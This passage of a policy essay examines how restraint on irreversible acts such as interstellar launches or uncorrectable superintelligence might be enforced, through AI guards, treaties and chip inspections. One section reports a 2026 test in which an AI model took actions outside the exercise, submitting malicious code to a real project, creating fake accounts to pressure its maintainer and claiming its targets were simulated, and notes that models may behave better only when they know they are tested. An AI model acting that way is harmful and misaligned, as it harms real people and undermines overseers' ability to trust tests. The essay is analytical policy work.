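Forethought starts from the problem that distance makes punishment useless. If settlers conquered a neighbouring galaxy, other galaxies might not find out for millions of years. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with communication delays of up to about three months, roughly the sailing time from England to Australia. Yet one lawless star system could harm all the others. It could start a wasteful race for resources, create suffering on an astronomical scale, or perhaps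 destroy everything within reach, for example by triggering "vacuum decay", a hypothetical change in the laws of physics that would spread at the speed of light and destroy all matter. Damon Binder estimates about a 25% chance that anyone could ever trigger it deliberately.

The plan would work as follows:

1. Every probe leaving the solar system carries a superintelligent nightwatchman. People might delay the launches until they have thought carefully about its design and rules, and know which technologies it must guard against.
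2. In the colony that the probe founds, the nightwatchman stays strong enough to defeat any challenge. It may have to monitor the growth of industry and make sure that any new superintelligence either shares its aims or cannot interfere with it.
3. No probe can leave the colony without a copy of the nightwatchman. Launches must also obey any limits on racing.
4. The nightwatchman prevents a short list of acts, such as seizing other people's property, destroying the universe or creating astronomical suffering. This probably requires checks on how the colony uses computers and other resources. In other matters the colony governs itself.
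5. Legitimate authorities can update the rules. A universal vote might add a prohibition, for example, or scientists might discover a new danger.
6. The nightwatchmen might switch themselves off once people had settled every reachable star and the expansion of the universe had carried the galaxies out of contact.

It could also enforce contracts between distant colonies and perhaps collect taxes for public goods, but a regime meant only to prevent irreversible acts could leave both out.

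This plan is meant to end a long reflection safely, not to enforce one, because people would use the reflection to decide what the nightwatchmen should forbid. Messages cross the solar system in hours, so distance gives little reason to build a nightwatchman there. A better reason is that fast probes are hard to catch. But an AI strong enough to defeat any challenge on Earth would be a singleton, with the dangers that brings. A restraint regime might instead install much weaker AI guards in particular launchers and replicator laboratories. These guards could halt a machine but not overpower a government.

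### What could go wrong with the guards

Forethought admits that its plan would be a lock-in. Rules that were too broad or too hard to change might prevent moral progress, while people could evade rules that were too narrow and rewrite rules that were too easy to change. Forethought argues that the alternatives, such as having a wise AI make every important decision in each star system, would lock in more. That is a fair comparison with other plans for settling the galaxy, but sending nightwatchmen is a much larger commitment than waiting, and updates could not reach the most distant colonies.

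Even a short list can involve difficult questions. A machine can measure how fast a probe leaves, but to prevent astronomical suffering it would need to know which minds can suffer and what counts as suffering. The supplement to *AI 2040*, as quoted by a commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A*, says that even a superintelligence might need considerable reflection to define torture and slavery precisely. These are among the questions that a long reflection is meant to answer.

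If every nightwatchman had the same design, one flaw could affect every colony. Using several designs would avoid this but make it more likely that at least one was flawed. For example, if each design independently had a 1% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that at least one of ten designs was flawed would be about 10%.

| Arrangement | Chance that at least one place lacks a working guard | Chance that every place lacks one |
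|---|---|---|
| One design everywhere | 1% | 1% |
| Ten designs, each guarding a tenth of the places | 9.6% | Practically zero |
| Two designs guarding every place together, either of which can stop a launch | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Using ten AI designs in different places is better than using one if the danger stays local, because most places will survive, though a single design is safer if one failure can ruin everything, as with vacuum decay or an escaped probe. Pairing two designs at every place is better still, but it would double the false alarms. It would also fit badly with Forethought's plan, since two guards that could each defeat any challenger might end up fighting each other.

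The plan also needs extraordinary reliability. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all colonies and the whole future, to be far below one. If a billion galaxies each contain a million settled star systems, keeping that number to 0.01 means each system's guard can have at most a one in 10^17 chance of ever failing. Guards in the solar system could be much less reliable. If 10,000 sites needed them for 1,000 years, the same standard would allow each site's guard a failure rate of one in a billion per year. Forethought says perfect reliability is not achievable today, but hopes that backups, error correction and software mathematically proven correct may allow it.

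Forethought treats surveillance as the decisive drawback. The guards might have to monitor every large industrial site in a star system, and some people would consider a future under such observation less free and therefore less valuable. Forethought wants monitoring to focus on the gravest dangers and hopes that guards won't need to watch individuals. It wouldn't trust any current government with such a system, which could easily be used to find political dissidents. Forethought says it would probably oppose the plan without a strong guarantee that the guards would enforce only the narrow list.

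### How today's systems behave

Current systems understand rules well enough to make treaty-following AI worth studying. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe an experiment in which researchers anonymously submitted AI-written legal arguments to the 2025 Jessup moot court competition, a student contest in international law. The arguments received average to superior scores, and a few were nearly perfect. Judges praised their organisation and clarity but found the legal analysis weaker.

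An AI system may also reach a legal conclusion in a different way from the one it describes. The law professors Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked AI models about customary international law, which depends on what governments do and what they believe the law requires. The models described the correct method and gave plausible answers, but further questions showed that they had searched the general literature, including reports by non-profit organisations, without applying that method. *Mind The Gap* (2026) identifies this as a technical gap in the proposal for treaty-following AI, which assumes that a system can reflect on legal issues and then refuse. If the written reasoning does not reflect how the system decides, an inspector who reads it could approve an unsafe agent.

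More worrying evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In July 2026, it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 internet access during exercises that involved retrieving protected data from a simulated network. AISI (2026) reported that, in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. No one was harmed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs.

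In these runs, the testers had asked the model to hack something, and the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally available models were off, so the results don't measure everyday behaviour. But unusual conditions would matter most to a restraint regime, because people planning a breach would deliberately create them.

Investigators then replayed the situation in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though the problems were especially prominent in Mythos 5.

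A rule against launching probes could fail in the same way. An agent might state the rule correctly when asked and still help with a launcher because it had persuaded itself that the project was a simulation or that someone had approved it. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it believes the situation is simulated.

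Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If it came from awareness, the models might behave worse whenever they thought nobody was testing them.

Even honest tests could not easily show that a system is reliable enough. If all 43 runs had been clean, the true failure rate could still plausibly have been as high as 7%. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a million attempts, testers would need about three million clean attempts under conditions like those of real use. Testers also cannot imitate in advance every trick that a determined government might try over several centuries.

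Reliability might come from design rather than testing. If engineers could prove that a simple program in a launcher's power supply would cut the current above a certain speed, that program would be far more trustworthy than a general-purpose AI's promise to refuse. But it would protect only that launcher. A general rule such as "do not help with a breach" covers many more situations, which makes it hard to prove that a system will follow it.

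### Systems that nobody has restrained

A group that trains its own AI can leave out other people's prohibitions. Training a leading model is expensive, so at first only a few governments and companies could do this. Altering an open-weight model is much cheaper. Its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run it or train it further. People already circulate copies of open models altered to stop refusing requests.

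One response is to keep an open model from learning the dangerous skill. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed hacking data before releasing the weights. Removing the data may not remove the skill, because hacking depends heavily on general programming, which Moonshot had worked hard to improve. According to its launch announcement, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, almost level with Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

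Skills relevant to building a probe might be just as hard to remove. A replicator would combine robotics, chemistry and manufacturing, and a model without any of those skills would be useless to ordinary customers. Developers could still withhold a few specific designs, as governments do with nuclear weapons, though a capable model might work them out on its own.

A model's limited ability can prevent harm that its safeguards do not. British and American government testers gave the earlier Kimi K3 41 real vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser's V8 engine. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 helped develop attacks without objection but could not manage the hardest levels. This limit weakens as models improve. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* pointed out that new techniques might also make older open models dangerous after their release. Publishing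 a model's weights is very hard to undo because nobody can recall every copy.

Controls on chips could limit who runs an unrestrained model. K3.1 Pro belongs to a class of models with about three trillion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, holding one in memory would take nineteen H100 chips, slightly more than the sixteen that the draft treaty on superintelligence would allow in an undeclared cluster. Ordinary computer memory could also hold one, but the model would run much more slowly.

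Some chips would probably escape control. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips. If the world has 20.2 million of them, the remaining 1.5% is about 300,000. That is the most a secret project could use, though the chips would probably have many different owners. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that continued, four years from now 300,000 chips could train a system that today would require more than the world's whole stock. Many of the chips would wear out by then, so it is especially important to prevent anyone from replacing them.

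### When partial coverage helps

In the earlier example of 1,000 actors, restraint had a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years. If built-in restraint removed 95% of the risk, that chance would rise to 95%. But the people most determined to break the ban would look for an unrestrained system, so covering 95% of users would remove much less than 95% of the risk. If half the risk remained, the chance would be 61%.

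How much partial coverage helps depends on the forbidden act.

| Act | What an unrestrained AI would need to do | Value of restraint in most other systems |
|---|---|---|
| Fast probe | Help build a replicator, an enormous launcher and its power supply | High while the builders depend on outside suppliers |
| Slow probe | Help build a replicator and a modest launcher | Mostly delay |
| Uncorrectable superintelligence | Improve itself or train a successor | High if the group lacks chips |
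| Permanent rule by one group | Defeat everyone else's defences | High if the restrained systems are stronger and protect others |
| Signal to extraterrestrials | Nothing | None |

A group seeking permanent rule has to beat its rivals, so with weaker AI it may never succeed, however much its systems improve. But to launch a slow probe, it only has to reach a fixed level of skill. If unrestrained systems stay one year behind the best restrained ones, they will be able to design a replicator one year after the restrained ones can. The delay is useful if others use it to find ways to detect replicator laboratories, but by itself it achieves very little in a reflection of 1,000 years.

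Suppliers could extend the restraint to people who don't use any of the restrained systems. A group building a fast probe would need enormous amounts of metal, electronics, energy and transport. If AI systems ran most mines, factories and shipping companies, they could refuse suspicious orders, much as banks refuse payments to people under sanctions. The group would then have to build its own industry from scratch, which would take longer and be easier to detect. This would work less well against a slow probe, since a replicator laboratory might need only ordinary supplies.

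### Who would choose the rules

The companies that train AI models currently decide what the models refuse. Anthropic's prohibition applies even when Anthropic is the user, but Anthropic could still train a new model without it. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that aligning AI with law is more legitimate than aligning it with values a company chooses, because lawmaking is public and citizens have some control over it. This argument is strongest in democracies. A system that followed a dictator's laws would help make the dictatorship permanent, which the reflection is supposed to prevent.

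Maas and Olasunkanmi make a similar case for treaties, which governments have at least negotiated and accepted. They concede that countries outside a treaty might consider it unjust, and that merely complying with treaties may be too low a standard. A treaty written only by the powers that possessed advanced AI would probably protect their interests best. Forethought leaves open who should vote on its nightwatchmen's prohibitions, and how.

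The rules would also need to let AI systems help people argue against the restraint, since the same systems might be helping people to reflect. A system that refuses to build a launcher should still help someone write the best case for launching. If it refused both, opponents of waiting would have worse advisers than everyone else, and their arguments would seem weaker than they were.

Publishing the rules would allow people to object to them, but would not show whether a model followed them. Maas and Olasunkanmi note that hidden instructions or further training can change a model's answers. Someone at the company could leave the published prohibition unchanged and train in a secret exception for one government or board of directors. Everyone else's systems would then refuse to help with a breach, so the group with the exception would face less competition.

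## Whether rival powers with advanced AI could hold to an agreement

Two governments that each suspected the other of training secret exceptions into its AI systems would want to inspect those systems before giving anything up. *AI 2040: Plan A*, the July 2026 AI Futures Project scenario whose scheme for sharing out galaxies appeared earlier, describes how this might go without a world government. Its agreement has to last only about eleven years, which is a much easier test than a long reflection.

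### What the two powers would agree to

In the scenario, companies would build superintelligence in 2030 if nobody stopped them. The 2029 agreement between the United States and China delays it until 2040. Astral Codex Ten and one of the scenario's authors, in *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, explain the main terms:

- The two governments take joint control of new AI chips and move nearly all existing ones into licensed data centres, which the other side's auditors can enter.
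- They set a ceiling on how capable AI may be and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they hold it at about the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe.
- Companies publish their training methods but keep their models' weights secret.
- Each country regulates its own companies and can see what the other's regulators are doing.
- Fast industrial growth driven by AI happens only in special economic zones that all parties monitor.

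Other countries follow the rules in return for a share of the wealth, but have little say in them.

A secret project could copy the methods if they were published. The proposal is to publish them anyway, because outsiders could then spot a dangerous technique early and companies would have less reason to invent techniques that competitors could copy at once. A co-author estimates what two more secretive versions of the proposal would gain and lose.

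| What leaves the data centres | Share of AI progress that a secret project could use | Share of safety-relevant information that outsiders get |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all training code and algorithms | 38% | 90% |
| Redacted reports from auditors who stay inside | 24% | 40% |
| Almost nothing | 7% | 0% |

The scenario uses the most open version. These numbers are one person's guesses, but the trade-off would exist whatever the true figures were.

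### Chips as hostages

"Mutually assured compute destruction" is a proposal meant to let the agreement fail without starting a new race. After the agreement began, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the agreement collapsed, neither country could defend its data centres, but each could destroy them before the other captured them. Both would then fall back on a smaller stock of chips that they had set aside in proportion to the balance of power before the deal. The proposal's co-author thinks more distant sites would make it more likely that the two countries would fight over the chips or that neither would bother to destroy them.

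Ordinary retaliation fails when a cheater can keep what it gained. This arrangement addresses that weakness because no party could leave the agreement with a very large stock of chips.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that nuclear deterrence relies on radar, which gives both sides much the same warning of a missile launch. A dangerous AI project gives no such signal, and the experts who would have to recognise one often disagree. A government might also destroy the chips for unrelated reasons. For example, if China's economy depended less on them than America's did, China might gain by destroying both countries' chips. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that exposed data centres would tempt each side to seize or sabotage the other's during a false alarm. The reserve stocks would ease these worries only a little, because by then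 most of both economies would run on the chips facing destruction.

The critic also complains that the deal has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds in 2031 that AI systems might learn on the job from small amounts of data. American regulators want to ban the technique and Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents shout at and threaten each other until China agrees to a ban that binds both countries. One of the authors replied that even this loose arrangement would improve on the present, and that they would gladly adopt a better one. That reply is reasonable, but a long reflection would produce such a dispute every few years for centuries, and a single unsettled dispute between two nuclear powers could end the reflection.

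### Even odds of lasting ten years

The authors expect the treaty to fall apart eventually, although one online commenter objected to it as though regulating data centres were meant to be a lasting solution. Friedman reports that the authors see a roughly 48% chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, which the co-author rounds to about 50%. Individual authors put the chance of anything like the plan happening at between 3% and 15%.

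Astral Codex Ten gives three reasons to finish within a decade or two. First, arms control treaties tend to lapse. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Second, a secret project with a small share of the world's chips might succeed after a decade or more. Third, better chips and algorithms will eventually let a university laboratory train a dangerous system, and then nobody could check whether a rival was keeping the deal.

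If the 48% risk repeated every decade, the agreement would have about a 14% chance of lasting thirty years, a one in 690 chance of lasting a century, and virtually no chance of lasting a thousand years. This probably overstates the danger, since treaties that survive their early years may become more stable, but the risk would have to fall enormously to give the agreement a realistic chance of lasting a thousand years.

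A long reflection could survive repeated collapses of its agreement, as long as the rival powers reached a new one each time before anyone did something irreversible. At the paper's rate, there would be about 65 collapses in 1,000 years. For a 90% chance of getting through all of them, the chance of an irreversible act during any one collapse could be no more than about one in 620.

If an agreement collapses, the risk depends heavily on how long the rivals have to reach a new one. Suppose they take five years on average, with the same chance of success at any time. If a race needs only one year to produce an uncorrectable superintelligence, it has an 82% chance of doing so before they agree. If it needs fifteen years, the chance is 5%. For the chance to fall to one in 620, the race would have to last about 32 years.

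One commenter on the announcement proposed a similar plan, in which governments would destroy many of the world's AI chips, the factories that make them and the machines that equip those factories, and disperse the engineering teams. The commenter expects that rebuilding the industry and training leading systems would take 10 to 20 years, and that countries might grow friendlier in the meantime, as France and Germany did after 1926. AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would be worth much more in a world with few other chips.

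China's experience gives some support to the estimate of 10 to 20 years. Another commenter, citing press reports, noted that China has spent years trying to build its own version of the most advanced chip-printing machine. A team in Shenzhen that included former employees of the Dutch manufacturer finished a prototype in 2025. It had not yet made a working chip, and the government's target for that was 2028. People rebuilding an industry they had lost might be faster, because they would already know what worked.

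### What inspectors could miss

Several commenters thought that better algorithms would make a limit on chips useless, because if somebody published a method for producing superintelligence on ordinary computers, anybody could use it. One of them wanted security clearances for AI researchers and criminal penalties for spreading advanced knowledge. Another worried that, because officials from both governments would sit in each other's laboratories under this proposal, both governments would know the method and either could run it in secret.

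The scenario's main proposal is to let AI improve mostly through extra chips, which inspectors can guard, while regulators hold back new algorithms. This also allows companies to use safer but less efficient methods. But as the world's computing power grows, inspectors must account for a larger share of it to be sure that nobody is hiding a given amount. To rule out a hidden stock equal to 100,000 H100 chips, they must account for 99.95% of the world's computing power if the total equals 200 million H100s, and 99.9999% if it equals 100 billion, the largest total in the scenario's privacy rules.

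Holding back algorithms, the other half of the answer, may be harder still. A commenter imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about making its AI more pleasant to use, after which the model seems slightly cleverer. American regulators, with 200 staff, are busy with complaints about bias and ocean wildlife. By the time they raise the matter, companies in Europe and America have copied the technique, and nobody thinks it is worth a diplomatic crisis. The commenter guesses that such regulation could slow progress by a factor of two at most. Rules usually erode this way, and the research ban in the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues could too.

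AI Futures Project worries less about secret government projects than about the deal collapsing. The co-author estimates a 20% chance that within ten years a secret project overtakes those under the deal, or comes close enough to force the parties to act. For the secret project in the scenario, AI Futures Project puts the chance below 10%. That project has computing power equal to about 500,000 H100s. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, half of them used for AI research, so the public effort has about 200 times as much. In this branch of the scenario, a secret project therefore needs more than a decade to do what companies working openly might have done in a year.

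It is unclear whether anyone could hide even that much. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* lists common reasons to doubt it: staff talk, foreign spies look for such things, and powerful models may need contact with customers to improve. But *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research group C4ADS, traces likely routes by which Nvidia chips still reach China despite American export controls. They include purchases by universities, shipments through South-East Asia and a $4.6 billion importer that American officials were already examining. Under Plan A both governments would track chips, which should close many of these routes. A government that meant to cheat, though, would protect its smugglers, much as some buyers can count on a lenient government now.

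One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog thought China would gain by signing and cheating even if its secret project failed, because the deal would have slowed the United States. But China would get that benefit even if it kept every promise, so the argument bears more on whether the United States would sign than on whether China would cheat.

Some conduct could not be verified at all. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) expects a combination of technical and political barriers for some activities, and finds that detailed rules for mobile devices with AI, such as weapons, face severe political difficulties. Inspectors can count a rival's data centres without learning much about its army, but its military will not let them read the software in a drone. This matters for the ban on permanent rule by one group, because robot soldiers are mobile devices with AI.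 Another commenter pointed to a footnote acknowledging that a cheat might hide research inside traffic that monitors approve, and asked for an estimate of how much could get through.

### Promises that outlast the strength behind them

Even perfect inspection would not solve what political scientists call the commitment problem. A government can promise not to exploit future strength, but nothing forces it to keep that promise once it is stronger. A rival that expects to weaken may therefore strike, race or cheat now, even though some bargain would leave both better off.

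Suppose two powers will eventually divide a prize worth 1, and that fighting over it would destroy a share c. The declining power would win a fight today with probability p, but later only with probability q. Fighting now is worth p(1 − c) to it. If it waits, its rival can get (1 − q)(1 − c) by fighting later and won't settle for less, so the declining power can expect at most 1 − (1 − q)(1 − c). Fighting now is better if:

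p − q > c / (1 − c)

The table applies this to two powers that start out equal, assuming that each one's chance of winning equals its share of their combined strength. It compares a world where they grow by 3% and 2% a year with one where AI raises those rates to 150% and 100%.

| Share of the prize that fighting destroys | Fall in the slower power's chances that makes it fight now | Time to fall that far at 3% and 2% | Time to fall that far at 150% and 100% |
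|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 points | 46 years | 2 years |
| 20% | 25 points | 113 years | 5 years |
| 30% | 43 points | 263 years | 11 years |
| A third or more | 50 points or more | Never | Never |

Diplomats would have decades to arrange compensation in the slow world but only a few years in the fast one. The model is crude because real powers can bargain as they go along and a slower power may not see what is coming. The bottom row is still encouraging, because neither government would have a reason to start a race, however fast the balance shifted, if both believed it would ruin a third of what they were competing for. This depends on what each government believes, so one that puts the damage at 10% will behave quite differently from one that puts it at 40%, even if they have the same evidence.

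Plan A tries to keep the balance of power from shifting by setting a common ceiling on AI and common limits on growth. Friedman argues that the deal itself would shift it. The terms that would attract Beijing, such as publishing algorithms and giving Chinese firms time to catch up, are the ones most likely to make the deal unacceptable to Washington. A deal that kept a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. In Friedman's view, no amount of monitoring can create a bargain where none exists, or give either side a reason to keep accepting the terms as leaders and technology change.

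This seems to be the best objection to the plan. The critic who asked whether it was a deal at all makes a related one, that China may not feel it needs saving. America's best models were perhaps eight months ahead, while China led in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. The reply conceded that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up or didn't notice the danger of being slightly behind, but America would then have more reason to. The losing side wants the agreement, so the two probably have to reach it while neither is sure which side is losing.

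### What AI would add to a promise

Advanced AI might make some promises much easier to believe. In the scenario, AI systems help develop reliable lie detectors by 2037, and one author thinks there is about a two-thirds chance of such devices if AI stops at the level of the best human experts. An inspector could then ask a minister whether there was a secret project. Small teams of auditors could also use AI systems to read far more records than people could.

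The scenario's more radical step comes around 2040, when governments hand control of nuclear weapons to AI systems that they have good reason to trust. Presidents still make ordinary decisions, but the AI systems refuse to launch an unprovoked attack or help with a coup. Later presidents can't undo this arrangement, so it gives rival powers the binding commitment they otherwise lack. Astral Codex Ten remarks that the world could then wait until 2100 for superintelligence if the AIs advised it.

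The proposed way to extend restraint from a decade to several decades depends on machines that nobody can overrule. Each rival would have to trust a system that the other had helped to build, and the failures of 2026 models in testing show that such trust is far off. A machine that held every country's nuclear weapons would also come close to being a singleton, and the powers would no longer be restraining one another in any important sense.

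Two changes measured in earlier sections work against these gains. AI can tilt the balance of power quickly, and dangerous projects are becoming cheaper. Lie detectors help when there are two governments and a few hundred officials to question, but they are much less useful when any of ten thousand laboratories could be breaking the agreement.

### Restraint as practised by December 2026

Nothing like Plan A exists, but on 30 November 2026 two leading companies and one government each moved some way towards it.

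Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, while smaller-scale research continued. It would also wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research that makes AI more capable. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, forecasters at AI Futures Project modelled the training delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

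That works out at roughly two or three weeks of waiting for each day gained. At that ratio, a company acting alone would have to stop for 14 to 21 years to delay dangerous AI by one year. In practice, a company that stopped for a year would fall behind, and any further waiting would delay almost nothing. The six weeks did almost nothing to hold back everyone else, but they may still have been worth taking, since the company also wanted time for its own safety work and a public delay may make it easier for others to follow.

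OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that each limit rise only after companies show adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they suggested measuring this by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. The proposal is close to Plan A's moving ceiling, but without the inspectors. Within days Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also published Anthropic's own figures and offered to cooperate. Two American companies that both say they want a limit, and whose staff understand the technology, could not immediately agree on what to measure, and rival governments would start with less goodwill.

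The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the Prime Minister's Office, describes a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will pursue the compact while it presides over the G20 in 2027. The compact would include more countries than Plan A needs. Its independent checks might eventually grow into verification, but a statement of principles does not commit any country to giving up chips.

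All three concern the next few months or years, and none would outlast a change of leadership or a fall in revenue unless other people took it up. They are evidence that fear of AI can produce some restraint even during a race. The nearest evidence on whether restraint could last for centuries is still arms control, where an agreement that lasts a few decades has done well.

### When it might work, and how soon to start

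Restraint among several powers looks feasible for a decade or two if only a few of them are able to break the agreement, breaking it requires something physical that inspectors can count, all sides expect a race to do great damage, and the balance of power changes slowly enough for them to renegotiate. They also need a way to settle disputes without wrecking each other's economies. For restraint to last centuries, either all these conditions would have to survive new technology, or people would need enough time after one agreement collapsed to make another before anyone did something irreversible.

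Most of these conditions are easier to meet early. Chip-making still has choke points, and two countries can do most of the enforcing. Two powers have only one relationship to manage, while twenty would have 190 pairwise relationships. The growth that would make waiting dangerous for a declining power has hardly begun.

The co-author warns that slowing down too early might use up political support, give away a lead and let chips pile up for a faster race afterwards, while researchers study systems that soon become obsolete. Verification also isn't ready. Astral Codex Ten expects the monitoring equipment to take a year or two to develop. The plan needs to cover about 99% of the world's AI computing power, but Friedman notes that the project's own assessment lists core parts of the work as not started or behind schedule.

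But these reasons not to halt AI early don't justify putting off the preparations. Harack thinks that near-term research and government policy can make later agreements cheaper and less of a security risk. Friedman would begin with narrow duties, limited inspections, concessions that either side can reverse and outside help with disputes, and would treat Plan A as a distant possible endpoint. This gradual approach seems more likely to survive an election, though it may be too slow if the scenario is right about 2030.

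The objection to starting early hardly applies to interstellar probes. Nobody can launch them yet, so a ban would neither give away a lead nor let a stockpile build up. Governments could therefore adopt MacAskill's clause in space law first, while the two or three that might be able to launch probes within a few decades still don't know which of them would win the race.

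## Whether it is right to coerce those who refuse to wait

A ban on interstellar launches would bind companies and settlers who never agreed to it, and governments might one day have to use force against them. The best argument for doing so has four premises:

1. A group that commits an irreversible act imposes a grave risk on everyone else, including people not yet born.
2. Those people have not consented to the risk.
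3. Other people may use proportionate force to stop someone from imposing such a risk.
4. Waiting costs the refusers less than their act could cost everyone else.

If all four hold, other people may make the refusers wait. The argument is strong against someone building a superintelligence that nobody could correct, but much weaker against a small group that only wants to live around another star.

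### What harm a launch would do

An uncorrectable superintelligence or a permanent ruler would threaten people alive now, so premise 1 holds for both. A probe is a harder case, because as far as anyone knows nobody lives where it is going.

Some writers think the danger would eventually come back to Earth. The Nautilus article *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* draws on evolutionary biology and international relations theory to argue that spreading through the universe could make human extinction more likely.

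Peppiatt worries more about the beings who would live in space settlements. *The Case Against The Stars*, written during an internship at the Center for Reducing Suffering, covers factory farming on other worlds, totalitarian colonies and suffering digital minds. It argues that nobody should now take an effectively irreversible step that carries a non-negligible risk of catastrophe. This applies when people cannot yet reliably prevent the catastrophe and could postpone the step without losing comparable benefits. Peppiatt thinks that starting to settle other stars meets all these conditions, but that people may be able to govern settlement within the solar system more reliably.

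This is a good reason for a group to hold back voluntarily, but a weaker reason for others to force it to hold back, because Peppiatt counts a risk as non-negligible whenever its probability is reliably above zero, and many ordinary projects might meet that standard. People also ought to do many things that nobody may force them to do, such as keeping a promise to a friend.

The other recent call for a moratorium concerns directed panspermia, the deliberate seeding of other worlds with life. According to Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar travel, the payload could be a one-kilogram container of freeze-dried bacterial spores. In *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, Sandberg expects that small countries and wealthy individuals will very soon be able to afford it.

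Soryl and Sandberg (2025), in *To seed or not to seed*, weigh two moral views. Biocentrists value life in itself, so they may see seeding dead planets as a duty. Welfarists care only about how living beings feel, and they fear that seeded microbes would evolve over billions of years into animals that mostly starve or get eaten, which could be worse than leaving the planet dead. Soryl and Sandberg lean towards opposite views, but both support a temporary moratorium until people can predict the long-term results. They want nobody to go ahead without widespread agreement among people interested in the long-term value of space. *Essays in space ethics* also recommends caution, because seeding might turn out extremely good or extremely bad.

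Centauri Dreams objects that all life involves suffering, yet people still choose to live. One reader there thought the argument for a moratorium would also imply that people should stop having children. But parents can look after a child, whereas nobody could look after a planet's animals for a billion years.

Panspermia is probably not urgent enough to justify much force. At Voyager 1's speed, about 17 kilometres per second, a container would take roughly 74,000 years to reach the nearest star, so later generations could overtake it if someone had recorded its course. Monitoring that flags only fast probes would miss such a launch, so the regime would need to record everything that leaves the solar system.

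Suppose instead that some settlers would treat their descendants well and never trouble Earth. People could still complain that the settlers had taken something that others might have wanted. John Stuart Mill would not have thought this complaint justified force. He argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others. He had in mind definite damage or a definite risk of it, and thought society should put up with "merely contingent" injuries. Settlers who reach a star first disappoint others much as the winner of a competitive examination does, and Mill thought society rightly allows this in examinations unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force.

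Mill's principle also doesn't help people who think the stars should stay untouched for their own sake. Wolf notes in *Environmental Ethics, Future Generations and Environmental Law* that anyone who accepts the principle may struggle to justify environmental laws, and a law protecting lifeless planets would be even harder to justify.

### Consent and unowned stars

Premise 2 is true, but it is also true of almost everything people do. Nearly every activity puts somebody at some risk, and, as *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice* points out, getting the consent of the unborn is strictly impossible. Locke argued similarly in *Second Treatise* (1689) that people would have starved if they had needed everyone's permission to gather acorns.

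The refusers have not consented to waiting either, and neither have later generations. But later generations could end the wait, and they couldn't recall a fast probe. The premise that it is wrong to impose risks without consent is more convincing if limited to permanent risks, which the people affected can neither refuse nor end.

The colonists would never have existed without the launch, so it is hard to say that the launch made them worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. One answer relies on rights. Davidson (2008) argues in *Wrongful Harm to Future Generations* that future people's rights to bodily integrity and personal property justify government action on climate change. On a similar view, someone born into slavery on a distant planet could have a complaint against whoever knowingly made that likely, even though they owe their existence to the same people.

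Locke thought that people could claim unowned things by working on them, at least if they left "enough, and as good" for others, as someone does who drinks from a river. A group that took one of the Milky Way's roughly hundred billion stars would easily pass this test. A group that sent out self-replicating probes might not, because if the number of stars it held kept doubling, it would have the whole galaxy after 37 doublings. Locke expected claims to stay modest because no one could work all the land or consume more than a little of what it produced. Self-replicating probes would remove the first limit, and the second would not restrain owners who wanted to fill galaxies with new minds.

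Locke treated land differently if a country had agreed to keep it in common. Nobody could fence off part of an English common without the other commoners' consent. The Outer Space Treaty, which forbids governments to claim territory in space, looks like a similar agreement, so its members can justly complain if another member breaks it. But Locke added that such a common belongs to the people who made the agreement, not to all mankind, so the argument has less force against people whose government never joined.

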